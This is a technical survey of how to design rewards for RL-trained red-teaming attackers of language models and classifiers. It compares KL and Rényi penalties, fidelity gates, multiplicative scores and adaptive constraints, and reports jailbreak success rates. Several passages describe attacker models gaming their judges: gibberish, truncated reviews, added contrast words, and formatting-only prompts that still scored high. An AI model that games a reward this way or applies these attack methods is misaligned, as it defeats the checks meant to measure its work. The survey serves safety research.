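*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) sets *R*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*), where *r*(*x*) is the judge's average probability that the target's reply is toxic. The ideal result is then exactly *π*\*. GFlowNet training can prevent collapse onto one text, but it doesn't make the attacker more faithful. In the film-review example at *β* = 0.1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would still drift 60% of the time.

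Lee and colleagues separately weighted harmfulness and the likelihood the starting model gave each prompt, and found the two weights hard to balance. Too much weight on harmfulness produced strange text that exploited the judge's mistakes, while too much on likelihood produced natural but harmless text. They added a second stage that retrained the starting model on the stored prompts that had passed a threshold on both scores, weighting each prompt equally. Against Gemma-2b-it, the share of toxic replies rose from 12% to 85%.

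Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, tested removing the starting model's likelihood from the reward. Their judge scored gibberish at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and an attacker with no other restraint learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks. With the loss above, multiplying the reward by the starting model's probability produced 14 distinct attacks, while withholding reward from texts with very improbable words produced 67. With a revised loss that compares pairs of texts, so that *Z* cancels, the counts were 20 and 108. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the likelihood term confines the attacker to the kind of text the starting model usually writes. The term keeps the text readable, but withholding reward from very improbable text also did so and left the attacker more room to explore.

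Yun and colleagues kept the likelihood term but changed the target. When the target is fixed, an attacker that has found an easy fault gains little by searching for a harder one. So after every 1,000 steps of a 5,000-step training run, they trained the target to refuse the attacks found so far. They then reset the attacker to its starting model and emptied its store of attempts, but kept the successful prompts in a separate collection. The old faults now earned little reward, so the attacker had to find new ones. The reset also removed any drift from the starting model that had built up during the round.

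*Active Attacks* compared its method's coverage with that of an ordinary GFlowNet by training one copy of a target on each method's attacks, then testing each copy on the other method's attacks. The copy trained on the GFlowNet's attacks still failed on 31.28% of the prompts from *Active Attacks*, while the copy trained on *Active Attacks* failed on 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts. The 31.28% figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 26 points, but the averages over four targets, 28% and 0.24%, show the same pattern.

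Targets trained on *Active Attacks* resisted an average of 99.71% of attacks from six sources, compared with 91.00% for those trained on the ordinary GFlowNet. This average understates the difference because two of the six sources rarely broke even untrained targets. The changes to the target added about 6% to the training time.

The prompts from *Active Attacks* also covered more subjects. Its published examples fall into six of the judge's eleven hazard categories, while those from each earlier method fall into one. The example for one category is an ordinary question about treating tetanus, so the count partly reflects what the judge flags. None of these results measures fidelity.

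### When the judge is wrong

The main theory of the KL penalty comes from training assistants, where a judge stands in for human opinion. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" judge, trained smaller judges on its preferences, and trained language models to please the smaller judges. As a model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

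*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the judge. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). The whole gain is gone at *d* = exp(*a*/*b*), which is 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate judge.

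Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting model, a larger penalty raised the small judge's score but not the gold score. It affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds for attackers, the penalty can limit how far an attacker moves from its starting model but cannot steer it towards faithful attacks along the way.

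*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail much more badly when the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. The paper writes the judge's score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. With heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while its true value barely changes.

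The trick is to behave like the starting model in nearly every attempt but produce a text with an error above *t* about once in *t* attempts. This adds at least 1 to the average score. The table compares the penalty for doing this when the starting model produces such an error with probability *e*^(−*t*) (a light tail) and *e*^(−√*t*) (a heavy tail).

| *t* | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
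|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.044 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.0090 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.0010 | 972 |

The exploit always adds about 1 nat of KL divergence with the light tail, but the amount becomes nearly zero with the heavy tail because KL divergence grows only logarithmically with how much more likely the rare text has become.

The last column shows the Rényi divergence of order 2, the remedy that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. It is the logarithm of the average of *π*(*x*)/*π*₀(*x*) over the attacker's texts. Because it averages the ratio itself, making a very rare text common raises the divergence sharply. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a family of heavy tails that includes this one. In their experiments, using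 Rényi divergence also kept the flawed judge's scores closer to the true ones than a KL penalty did.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward also rules out the catastrophe, and many attackers' judges give scores between 0 and 1. Under a KL penalty, such a judge can make a text at most exp(1/*β*) times as likely as under the starting model. At *β* = 0.1 that limit is a factor of 22,026, so the model can still drift even though the reward can't become infinite. Two open-source judges that Kwa and colleagues tested also seemed to be light-tailed. A search for extreme inputs found one that would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence.

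For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty eventually raises the true value without limit, provided that the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it. The error is not independent when an attacker's judge ignores fidelity, because the judge then overrates texts that have lost their meaning, making the error largest where the true value is low. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao's gold scores fell.

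A judge trained on a fixed set of comparisons is unreliable wherever the set has few examples, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a model out of those regions. They use the χ² divergence, which is the average of (*π*(*x*)/*π*₀(*x*) − 1)² over the starting model's texts. With this penalty, the largest factor by which a text's probability can be multiplied grows roughly in proportion to 1/*β* instead of exponentially, according to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025).

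In the film-review example, a penalty of *β*/2 times the χ² divergence gives 6% drift at *β* = 0.1 and 11% at *β* = 0.05. The KL penalty gives 60% and 99.6% at the same values. A larger *β* would bring the KL figures down to the same level, so the advantage of the χ² penalty is that a badly chosen weight does less damage. Like the Rényi divergence, the χ² divergence measures distance from the starting model and contains no information about meaning.

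### A penalty and a limit

With a KL penalty of fixed weight, the attacker moves further from the starting model when the reward for doing so is larger. A KL limit instead caps the distance, and the weight needed to enforce the cap changes with the reward. Suppose a tougher target lowers the score for faithful rewrites from 0.5 to 0.3, while drifted ones still earn 1.0. With a penalty at *β* = 0.1, the share of drifted rewrites rises from 60% to 92%. With a limit of 2.1 nats, the share stays at 60%, and the weight that enforces the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.14.

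A strict limit on the KL divergence from the starting model also limits how often the trained model drifts. Grouping texts into drifted and faithful can only lower the divergence, so the divergence between the two models' shares of drifted and faithful texts can't exceed the limit. If the starting model drifts 1% of the time, a limit of 0.1 nats keeps drift below about 8%. The same limit also keeps any type of faithful attack that the starting model writes 1% of the time below about 8%.

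Kwa and colleagues think a limit on distance from the starting model could be worse than a penalty when errors are heavy-tailed. With a penalty, an attacker can keep improving its true value if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Under a limit, improving true value and exploiting errors both use up the permitted distance. Making a rare exploit more extreme raises the score a great deal, so the attacker scores higher by using the distance for that and letting true value fall. This argument is based on a simplified model and is not a theorem.

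Some algorithms also limit how far the policy moves in one update. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm in Gao's experiments, discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. This slows the attacker but doesn't hold it near the starting model, since many small moves can add up. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

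The right limit also depends on the optimisation method. Picking the best of 1,000 attempts corresponds to a divergence of only 5.9 nats, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than this kind of selection to reach the same gold score. A limit that leaves reinforcement learning enough room to improve may therefore be too loose to stop a method that needs less divergence from exploiting the judge.

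## Gates that withhold credit from unfaithful attacks

A penalty sets a price on infidelity, and an attacker that gains enough harmfulness can pay it. A gate makes the reward for harmfulness depend on fidelity. In its hard form, with *τ* as a threshold that the developer chooses,

*r* = *h* if *f* ≥ *τ*, and *r* = 0 otherwise

In the earlier example of two rewordings of a film review, the drifting one has a harmfulness of 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.4, and the faithful one has 0.5 and 0.9. With *τ* at 0.8, the drifting one earns 0 and the faithful one earns 0.5. Against the tougher classifier, where the faithful rewording has a harmfulness of only 0.2, they earn 0 and 0.2. The faithful rewording earns more against both classifiers, whereas a penalty weight of 1 kept the attacker faithful only against the first. A developer who uses a gate doesn't need to know how much the attacker could gain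 by drifting.

Gates also cause less trouble than penalties under group normalisation. A gate gives an unfaithful attempt a reward of 0, the same as a faithful attempt that does no harm. In a group with one unfaithful attempt, two faithful but harmless ones and one success, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The success's advantage is then 2.31 higher than that of the harmless attempts, compared with 0.22 higher under a penalty of 10. However, the update discourages the unfaithful attempt no more than it discourages the harmless ones.

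The threshold also creates a step in the reward. A rewording with a fidelity of 0.79 gets no more credit than gibberish, while raising its fidelity to 0.80 gets it as much as a perfect paraphrase. If lower fidelity makes the target easier to fool, the attacker will tend to reduce fidelity until it reaches the threshold. The developer's choice of *τ* therefore roughly determines how faithful the attacks will be, as far as the judge can measure it.

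### Five tests for a paraphrase

Roth and colleagues built a hard gate into the training of an attacker that rewrites whole sentences. They began with a model that already paraphrased well and trained it against sentiment classifiers for film reviews and financial news. With *C* and *C*′ again as the classifier's confidence in the correct label before and after the attack, the reward is

*r* = max(0, min(10, 35 × *δ* × (*C* − *C*′)))

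The factor *δ* is 1 if the rewrite passes all five tests below and 0 if it fails any of them.

| What the test protects | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| True label | A language-inference model gives a probability below 0.2 that the rewrite contradicts the original |
| Meaning | The two sentences' embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Grammar | A language model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the rewrite is an acceptable sentence |
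| Length | The rewrite is within 30 characters of the original's length |
| Plain phrasing | The rewrite doesn't begin or end with an added contrast phrase such as "however" |

The reward reaches its cap of 10 when confidence falls by 10/35, or about 0.29, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.66 earns as much as a fall from 0.95 to 0.05. The cap removes the incentive to push a rewrite past that point, where the attacker would be most likely to change the meaning. But a classifier with two labels would still be right at 0.66, so the attacker can earn the full reward without changing the label, and the reward and the success rate measure slightly different things.

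Before each update, the researchers reduce each rewrite's reward by the average reward of earlier rewrites of the same sentence and by a KL penalty with a weight of 0.4. A rewrite that fails the gate earns 0, so if the earlier average was 4, it counts as −4 before the KL penalty, and the attacker becomes less likely to write it. If the earlier average was 0, only the KL penalty is left, which draws the attacker back towards the original paraphraser.

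At test time the attacker generated 48 candidates for each sentence, and an attack succeeded if at least one candidate changed the label and passed every test. The results below use beam search, which looks for the candidates to which the attacker assigns the highest probability. In the third task, a classifier predicted the type of answer a question calls for, such as a place or a person.

| Texts and target | Success, untrained | Success, trained | Successful candidates per text, trained |
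|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14.5% | 85.5% | 19.6 of 48 |
| Financial news | 11.3% | 88.1% | 27.6 of 48 |
| Questions, BERT classifier | 42.2% | 95.8% | 26.6 of 48 |
| Questions, DistilBERT classifier | 47.4% | 97.9% | 28.3 of 48 |

For the first two rows, Roth and colleagues trained with three random seeds and kept the run that did best on separate validation texts. The paper's prose gives lower figures for beam search, 61.9% and 82.0%, which may be averages over runs, since results varied widely between seeds. The rows for questions are averages of three runs, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking a good seed.

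The last column is closer to joint success because it counts single candidates. By the automatic tests, about 41% of the film-review rewrites and 58% of the financial ones fooled the classifier and stayed valid. The model probably found fewer distinct attacks than these shares suggest, because the beam-search candidates differed only slightly from one another. When the attacker sampled its candidates at random instead, success on film reviews rose only from 30.6% to 46.8%.

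The researchers imposed the same five tests on attacks that search for word substitutions. The strongest of these succeeded on 93.9% of the film reviews, with an average of 976 queries to the classifier per text, and on 91.2% of the financial sentences, with an average of 1,331. The trained attacker always used 48 queries per text because it had learned during training what passes the tests, which a search has to work out again for each text.

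### What got through the gate

An attack can pass the tests without keeping the label. To check this, three of the paper's authors rated attacks on 41 financial sentences without knowing which method had written each one, and decided by majority vote whether the sentiment was preserved. It was preserved in 59% of the trained attacker's examples, 50% of those from the strongest word-substitution attack, and all of the untrained paraphraser's.

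Every rated text had passed the same tests. The gate made no visible mistakes on the untrained paraphraser's output, but about two-fifths of the trained attacker's texts that passed had changed sentiment. Training probably caused this difference, because reversing a sentence's sentiment is an effective way to lower a classifier's confidence, and the gate blocks only the reversals that its tests detect. The reward then makes undetected reversals more common. A developer who checks a gate only on ordinary paraphrases before training can therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

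The check was small and favours the untrained model, which had successfully attacked only 18 of the 41 sentences, presumably the easier ones. The trained attacker's texts came from a run with a more varied form of beam search, where the success rate was about 80% instead of 88.1%. Multiplying 80% by 59% would not give the joint success rate, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of rewrites.

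Roth and colleagues added two of the five tests because the attacker got round the other three. In early runs it learned to cut a review down to a couple of words, and to add "however" or "nonetheless" at the beginning or end, which softens a sentence's apparent sentiment whatever its true class. They adjusted the reward several times, then wrote the length and phrasing tests to stop these two exploits. A gate built this way covers only exploits that someone has noticed, and they tolerated some of those, including repeated phrases and stray telephone numbers.

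When the target has many labels, a rewrite that changes the meaning can still reveal a real fault. The trained attacker turned "Where does one find Rider College?" into "How does one find Rider College?", and the classifier changed its predicted answer type from a location to an abbreviation. The two questions may have different true labels, but neither asks for an abbreviation, so the new prediction is wrong. With only two labels, as for the film reviews, a rewrite that reverses the meaning also reverses the true label, so the changed prediction is correct.

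### When a whole group fails

Under group normalisation, the attacker learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail the gate, because every reward is zero. If each attempt independently has probability *q* of earning any reward, all *G* attempts in a group earn zero with probability (1 − *q*)^*G*. The table uses group sizes of 8, from the single-turn attackers of Bullwinkel and colleagues, 12, from the bank's loop, and 16, from EvoSafety, a system discussed below.

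| Chance that an attempt earns reward | Empty groups of 8 | Empty groups of 12 | Empty groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 7% | 3% |

Each added test lowers *q*. If attempts pass each of five independent tests 80% of the time, only 33% pass all five. If 15% of those also do harm, *q* is about 5%, and about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts are wasted because no attempt in them earns a reward. More groups are wasted when some tasks are harder than others. If half the tasks have no chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance per attempt, the average is still 5%, but 64% of groups of twelve earn nothing, compared with 54% when every task has a 5% chance.

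When all the attempts at a task have drifted equally far, a fixed penalty cancels out, and the update favours the most harmful of them. A gate prevents this, but it also gives the attacker no guidance towards more faithful rewrites. Rewrites with fidelities of 0.1 and 0.75 both earn 0, so the attacker can't learn that the second was nearly good enough.

A graded harmfulness score, such as Liu and colleagues', does not help a group that has failed a fidelity gate, because the gate multiplies every harm score in the group by zero.

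One remedy is to switch the gate on late. *FACES* (2026), which trains a model for emotional-support conversations, first adds together scores for correct formatting and reply quality. It introduces gates only after this warm-up, when the model already produces valid replies fairly reliably. An attacker that begins as a good paraphraser has a similar advantage.

In the main stage, *FACES* sets both the reward and the advantage of an invalid reply to zero. With zero reward alone, an invalid reply in the group with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would have an advantage of −0.58, and the update would make it less likely. With zero advantage, it doesn't contribute to the update. This keeps the model from learning too much from invalid replies, but it also removes the direct pressure to stop producing them.

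### Checking the prompt or the reply

A gate can check the attacker's text or the target's reply. The five tests above check only the attacker's text, so the developer can run them before querying the target and skip the query if the text fails. A gate on the reply can run only after the query.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, argue for the check that takes less compute. (They are not the group that proposed the Rényi penalty.) Their system, EvoSafety, trains an attacker and a separate defence model in turn. A judge scores the target's reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, for a reward of 0, ½ or 1. The attacker receives this reward only if the similarity between its prompt and the original request exceeds a threshold.

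Zhang and colleagues show that without the gate, the attacker's reward kept rising during training while its prompts preserved less and less of the requests' intent. In one case the final prompt contained only rules for formatting an answer, and the judge still gave it a high score. They attribute this to quirks of the judge that the attacker had learned to exploit. This is good evidence that their attacker needed some gate, but not that a gate on the prompt is better than one on the reply.

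For that choice they offer a mathematical argument. Let *φ* turn a text into an embedding of length 1, so that the similarity between two texts is the inner product of their embeddings. Write *x* for the request, *p* for the prompt and *g*(*p*) for the average embedding of the target's replies to *p*. The average similarity between reply and request is then ⟨*φ*(*x*), *g*(*p*)⟩. Now assume that, for prompts close to the original intent, *g*(*p*) is roughly a linear function of the prompt's embedding, *Wφ*(*p*) + *b*, where *W* is a matrix and *b* a vector. Substituting gives

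average reply similarity ≈ ⟨*W*ᵀ*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*p*)⟩ + constant

The similarity between prompt and request is ⟨*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*p*)⟩. Both expressions measure how far the prompt's embedding points in a particular direction, which is *φ*(*x*) for the prompt's similarity and *W*ᵀ*φ*(*x*) for the reply's. If these directions are almost the same, prompts that resemble the request will usually get replies that resemble it too. If they are at right angles, the prompt's similarity to the request barely predicts the reply's.

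The paper's main text describes this as a proof that the gate is valid, but the appendix describes prompt similarity only as an easy-to-compute candidate that needs testing, since nothing guarantees that the directions agree. Another weakness is that the linear assumption covers only prompts that have kept the intent, while a gate is meant to catch prompts that have lost it.

The empirical support is also thin. Zhang and colleagues plot prompt similarity against reply similarity, but their ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, never remove the gate or apply it to the reply instead. The published procedure also saves no queries, because it sends every prompt to the target and applies the gate afterwards, when it computes the reward. The paper's cost estimate likewise includes one reply for every attempt. If 30% of prompts failed the gate, checking prompts before sending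 them would save 30% of the queries.

The two checks also catch different failures. In the chocolate-cake example, a prompt that plainly asks for the recipe passes the prompt gate even if the reply contains a telephone number instead, and only a check on the reply would withhold the reward. A prompt that never mentions cake may still draw out the recipe, and a gate on the prompt would then reject a real success. Checking the prompt therefore suits attackers that must preserve a given text. For attackers that have a goal and can choose their own wording, the reply is better evidence, and a prompt check can at most serve as a first filter that takes little compute.

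*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) uses such an ordering for software agents. If the agent fails to produce a patch, the method does not compute the later scores for the agent's individual steps.

### Multiplying by a fidelity score

A graded gate scales the reward by fidelity instead of applying a cutoff. The reward is *h* × *f*, so it can never exceed the fidelity score, however harmful the attempt is. Of the two film-review rewordings, the faithful one earns 0.45 and the other earns 0.36. Unlike a hard gate, a graded gate still distinguishes between a near miss and gibberish, provided that both do some harm.

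Multiplication doesn't guarantee fidelity, though, because doubling the harmfulness makes up for halving the fidelity. Against the tougher classifier, the drifting rewording again gets the higher reward, 0.36 compared with 0.18 for the faithful one. A developer can give fidelity more weight by raising it to a power. With *h* × *f*², the rewards against that classifier become 0.14 for the drifting rewording and 0.16 for the faithful one, so the faithful one narrowly wins, but the developer then has one more number to choose before training.

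Bullwinkel and colleagues use a graded gate in AdvGRPO, their system for training attackers and defenders. A language model reads the target's reply and gives it three scores from 0 to 10: *a* for alignment with the attack's goal, *c* for harmful content and *d* for detail. The reward for the reply is

*A* = *a*(*c* + *d*)/200

The table compares this reward with a plain average of the three scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

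| Reply | *a*, *c*, *d* | *a*(*c* + *d*)/200 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and detailed, mostly off the goal | 2, 9, 9 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| On the goal, moderately harmful and detailed | 9, 5, 5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| On the goal, detailed and harmless | 10, 0, 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Harmful and detailed, wholly off the goal | 0, 10, 10 | 0 | 0.67 |

The first reply scores slightly higher than the second under the average, but the second scores two and a half times as high under the product. The product also gives the attacker the most incentive to improve whichever score is lowest, whereas an average rewards every point equally. At (2, 9, 9), one more point of alignment adds 0.09 to the product reward and one more point of harm adds 0.01. At (9, 5, 5), the gains are 0.05 and 0.045.

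The third reply is detailed but harmless, yet it earns 0.50, more than the moderately harmful one, because the formula adds harm and detail inside the brackets. Half credit for a relevant answer may help an attacker that has not yet succeeded, but it could also lead the attacker to settle on eliciting relevant, harmless answers. The system doesn't count such a reply as a success, since it ends a conversation early only when *A* exceeds 0.9.

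Multiplying all three scores would close this gap but make the reward more sensitive to the judge's errors, a danger that *FACES* points out. Suppose the true scores are (9, 5, 5) and the judge may be wrong by one point on each. Then *a*(*c* + *d*)/200 ranges from 0.32 to 0.60, a factor of 1.9, while the full product, *acd*/1000, ranges from 0.13 to 0.36, a factor of 2.8. *FACES* deals with this sensitivity by averaging three related scores for understanding the user and multiplying only by the scores it treats as essential.

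*SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains reasoning models, instead prevents any single flaw from reducing the reward to zero. It multiplies the reward by 1 − *λx* for each kind of flaw, where *x* is the share of reasoning steps with that flaw and *λ* is less than 1. For an attacker, the corresponding factor would be 1 − *λ*(1 − *f*). This would preserve some signal when every attempt is unfaithful, but it would also weaken the gate. At *λ* = 0.8, the drifting film-review rewording would earn 0.47 and the faithful one 0.46, which reverses their order under the full product.

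### A gate in one channel does not bind another

AdvGRPO has a second graded gate, which applies to the attacker's prompt. The prompt score, *P*, is a score for faithfulness to the goal multiplied by the sum of two other scores, one for coherence and one for following the attacker's instructions. A fluent prompt that is unfaithful to the goal therefore gets a *P* close to zero.

But the system adds *P* and the reply score *A* rather than multiplying them. It first normalises each score within the group, following *GDPO*, then weights the results by 0.5 and 1. A group might contain one attempt with an unfaithful prompt and a high reply score, and three with faithful prompts and weak replies.

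| Attempt | *A* | *P* | Advantage, scores normalised and added | Advantage, normalised *A* × *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful prompt | 0.9 | 0 | 0.87 | −1.73 |
| Each of three faithful prompts | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.29 | 0.58 |

The update makes the unfaithful prompt more likely even though it has the lowest possible prompt score. A final rescaling across the batch changes the size of these advantages but not their signs. *P* would cancel *A* in this group only if the two had equal weights.

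Whether this does damage depends on why the reply scored well. If the target did what the goal described, an attacker that is free to choose its wording has succeeded, and a veto would have thrown away a useful finding. If the judge wrongly gave the reply credit, the prompt score can't stop the attacker from learning to repeat the trick. The same applies to a fixed rule that sets *P* to zero when the attacker appears to be answering the request itself instead of writing an attack, because the rule leaves *A* unchanged.

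Other systems add their fidelity terms without a gate. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker gets one reward for preserving the intent of a given prompt and others for harmful replies, refusals and formatting, so it can lose the intent reward and still keep the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language-model agents, describes the same weakness in a weighted sum of correctness, grounding and cost. The sum shaped behaviour better than correctness alone, but every term counted whether or not the answer was right.

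### Results and loss of variety

In multi-turn conversations, an attack can gradually move away from its goal, a problem *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) named intent drift. AdvGRPO counters this by scoring every reply against the original goal, so a turn that strays from that goal earns little reward even if the conversation reads smoothly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attackers against GPT-4.1 and tested them on two standard sets of harmful goals. The success rates below are the shares of goals for which a separate classifier labeled the target's reply harmful. The ranges cover both sets and attackers of different sizes.

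| Attack | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single turn | 0% to 33% | 70% to 80% |
| Up to five turns | 28% to 60% | 85% to 91% |

Against three targets not used in training, the largest attacker succeeded on 61% to 78% of the goals in a single turn and on 82% to 93% over several turns. The attackers had evidently learned more than the quirks of one target. The prompt and reply scores both rose during training. But the success rates don't measure joint success, and no version of the attacker was trained without the gates, so the results don't show how much fidelity the gates preserved. Training also included a KL penalty, as the paraphraser's did.

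The attackers settled on a narrow set of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this, an entropy bonus and rescaling the updates to individual tokens to keep the overall entropy steady. They trained three attackers for 200 steps each and took eight attacks per goal from each.

| Method | Success | Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | Distance in meaning (higher is more varied) |
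|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rescaled updates | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased variety slightly but lowered success by about ten points, and a bonus 50% larger made the text incoherent. Even the more varied attacks were mostly superficial variations on the same approach. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which reinforces any framing that works reliably and gives no credit for finding another. A fidelity gate doesn't prevent this, because every copy of a faithful attack passes it. Roth and colleagues' paraphraser similarly inserted the same effective phrases into many different sentences.

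### Multiplying compared with adding

None of these attacker studies trains the same attacker once with a product and once with a sum. Bullwinkel and colleagues' ablation changes how the system combines its channels but keeps the product within each channel. Beutel and colleagues come closest to a comparison, reporting that multiplying their terms for style and length best kept the attacker from ignoring any of them.

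Direct comparisons do exist for other kinds of model. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that answer questions about images and scores three things: the decision whether to reason at length, the quality of the reasoning, and the answer. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them raised accuracy from 46.1% to 49.4% on MathVision, from 60.7% to 63.8% on LogicVista and from 63.8% to 66.1% on MMMU. With the average, the model could make up for a poor decision or poor reasoning by getting the answer right. An attacker trained on a sum can likewise make up for lost fidelity with harmfulness, so multiplying would probably help there too. The size of the effect may differ, since an attacker has more to gain from abandoning its task than a model trying to answer a question correctly.

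*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trains models to give shorter answers, and compares multiplying the quality reward by a length score with a hard gate, which applies the length score only when quality passes a threshold. The two methods are equivalent when answers are either right or wrong, because multiplying by a reward of 0 or 1 also applies the length score only to right answers. When quality was a matter of degree, multiplication shortened the answers and matched ordinary training for quality, while hard gates at several thresholds gave lower quality and answers that were too short. The paper attributes the gates' results to the instability of the step at the threshold.

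These results favour a graded gate when the judge's scores are reliable. *SAIL-RL* warns that language models struggle to score consistently on a fine scale. Every error in the fidelity score changes the reward under a graded gate, but under a hard gate an error matters only if it moves an attempt across the threshold.

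## Constraints whose weight adjusts during training

With a fixed penalty, the developer picks a weight and finds out after training how faithful the attacks are. If they have drifted too far, the developer has to guess a larger weight and train again. With an adaptive constraint, the developer picks the level of fidelity, and the training procedure searches for a weight that produces it.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

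In a constrained decision problem, a policy earns a reward and also runs up one or more costs. The best policy is the one with the highest average reward among those that keep every average cost within its limit. Take an attacker with average harmfulness *H*(*π*) and average fidelity *F*(*π*), and let *τ* be the lowest average fidelity that the developer will accept. The problem is to

maximise *H*(*π*) subject to *F*(*π*) ≥ *τ*

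The Lagrangian puts the objective and the limit into one expression:

*L*(*π*, *λ*) = *H*(*π*) + *λ*(*F*(*π*) − *τ*)

The weight *λ* is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. Training changes the attacker to make *L* larger and changes *λ* to make *L* smaller. When fidelity is below the floor, the bracket is negative, so raising *λ* lowers *L*. When fidelity is above the floor, lowering *λ* does so. The slope of *L* with respect to *λ* is *F* − *τ*, and a step of size *η* down that slope gives the update

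new *λ* = max(0, old *λ* + *η*(*τ* − *F*))

The violation is *τ* − *F*. The table shows three updates with a floor of 0.8, a step of 0.2 and a starting weight of 0.5.

| Average fidelity of the batch | Violation | Old *λ* | New *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

At each update, the attacker trains on an ordinary penalty, because the term *λ*(*F* − *τ*) differs from −*λ*(1 − *F*) only by *λ*(1 − *τ*), which is the same for every policy. Unlike the weight of a fixed penalty, *λ* changes from one update to the next.

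Adjusting the weight during training solves the problem of a weight that suits one target and fails on another. In the film-review example, the drifting and faithful rewordings tie at a weight of 0.8 against the first classifier and 1.4 against the tougher one. Suppose *λ* starts at 0 and the attacker always drifts, with a fidelity of 0.4. The violation is 0.4, so *λ* grows by 0.08 per update, reaching 0.8 after ten updates and passing 1.4 after eighteen. The developer sets the same floor for both classifiers and doesn't need to know the weight at which the rewordings tie for either one.

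The example also shows why these weights tend to swing. Suppose the attacker switches completely to the faithful rewording as soon as *λ* passes 0.8. Its fidelity rises to 0.9, which is 0.1 above the floor, and *λ* falls by 0.02 per update until drifting scores higher again. One rise of 0.08 offsets four falls of 0.02, so the attacker drifts in one update out of five. Its fidelity averages 0.8 over the cycle, although no single batch has that fidelity. A real attacker changes more gradually, but it can still overshoot in both directions. The limit also applies only to the average, so some attempts can drift as long as others are faithful enough to compensate.

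### Harmfulness as a threshold

DiveR-CT, by Zhao and colleagues, applies multipliers to an attacker that invents its own prompts. It starts from the fixed-weight objective of Hong and colleagues, which maximises harmfulness and novelty together. DiveR-CT keeps the novelty terms, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty as rewards with fixed weights, but turns the toxicity and gibberish terms into constraints. The judge's average probability that the target's reply is toxic must reach a threshold, such as 0.7, and the average gibberish score must stay below 0.1. Once the attacker satisfies both limits, further gains in toxicity add very little to its reward, so it can concentrate on variety.

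The argument for a threshold is that a developer who wants to find many different faults has little reason to prefer a reply scored 0.96 to one scored 0.83. The judge is also not accurate enough to rank replies with scores this close, and a person might well find the lower-scored one worse.

DiveR-CT's update multiplies the old weight by exp(*ηλv*), where *v* is the violation, instead of adding to it. This keeps the weight positive, but a small weight grows back slowly. With a step of 0.2 and a violation of 0.2, a weight of 1 rises to 1.04, as it would under the additive rule. A weight of 0.1 rises only to 0.1004, where the additive rule would give 0.14.

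Zhao and colleagues ran DiveR-CT at three thresholds and compared each run with a fixed-weight run that had about the same success rate. For the two lower thresholds, they had to tune the fixed weight on harmfulness to match the rates. Success is the share of prompts whose replies the judge scores above 0.5. The variety columns use the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different prompts a sample contains. The scores here appear to be given as a share of the sample's size.

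| Method | Setting | Success | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness and KL penalty only | weight 1.0 | 88.5% | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Fixed weights | weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.526 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.728 | 0.110 |
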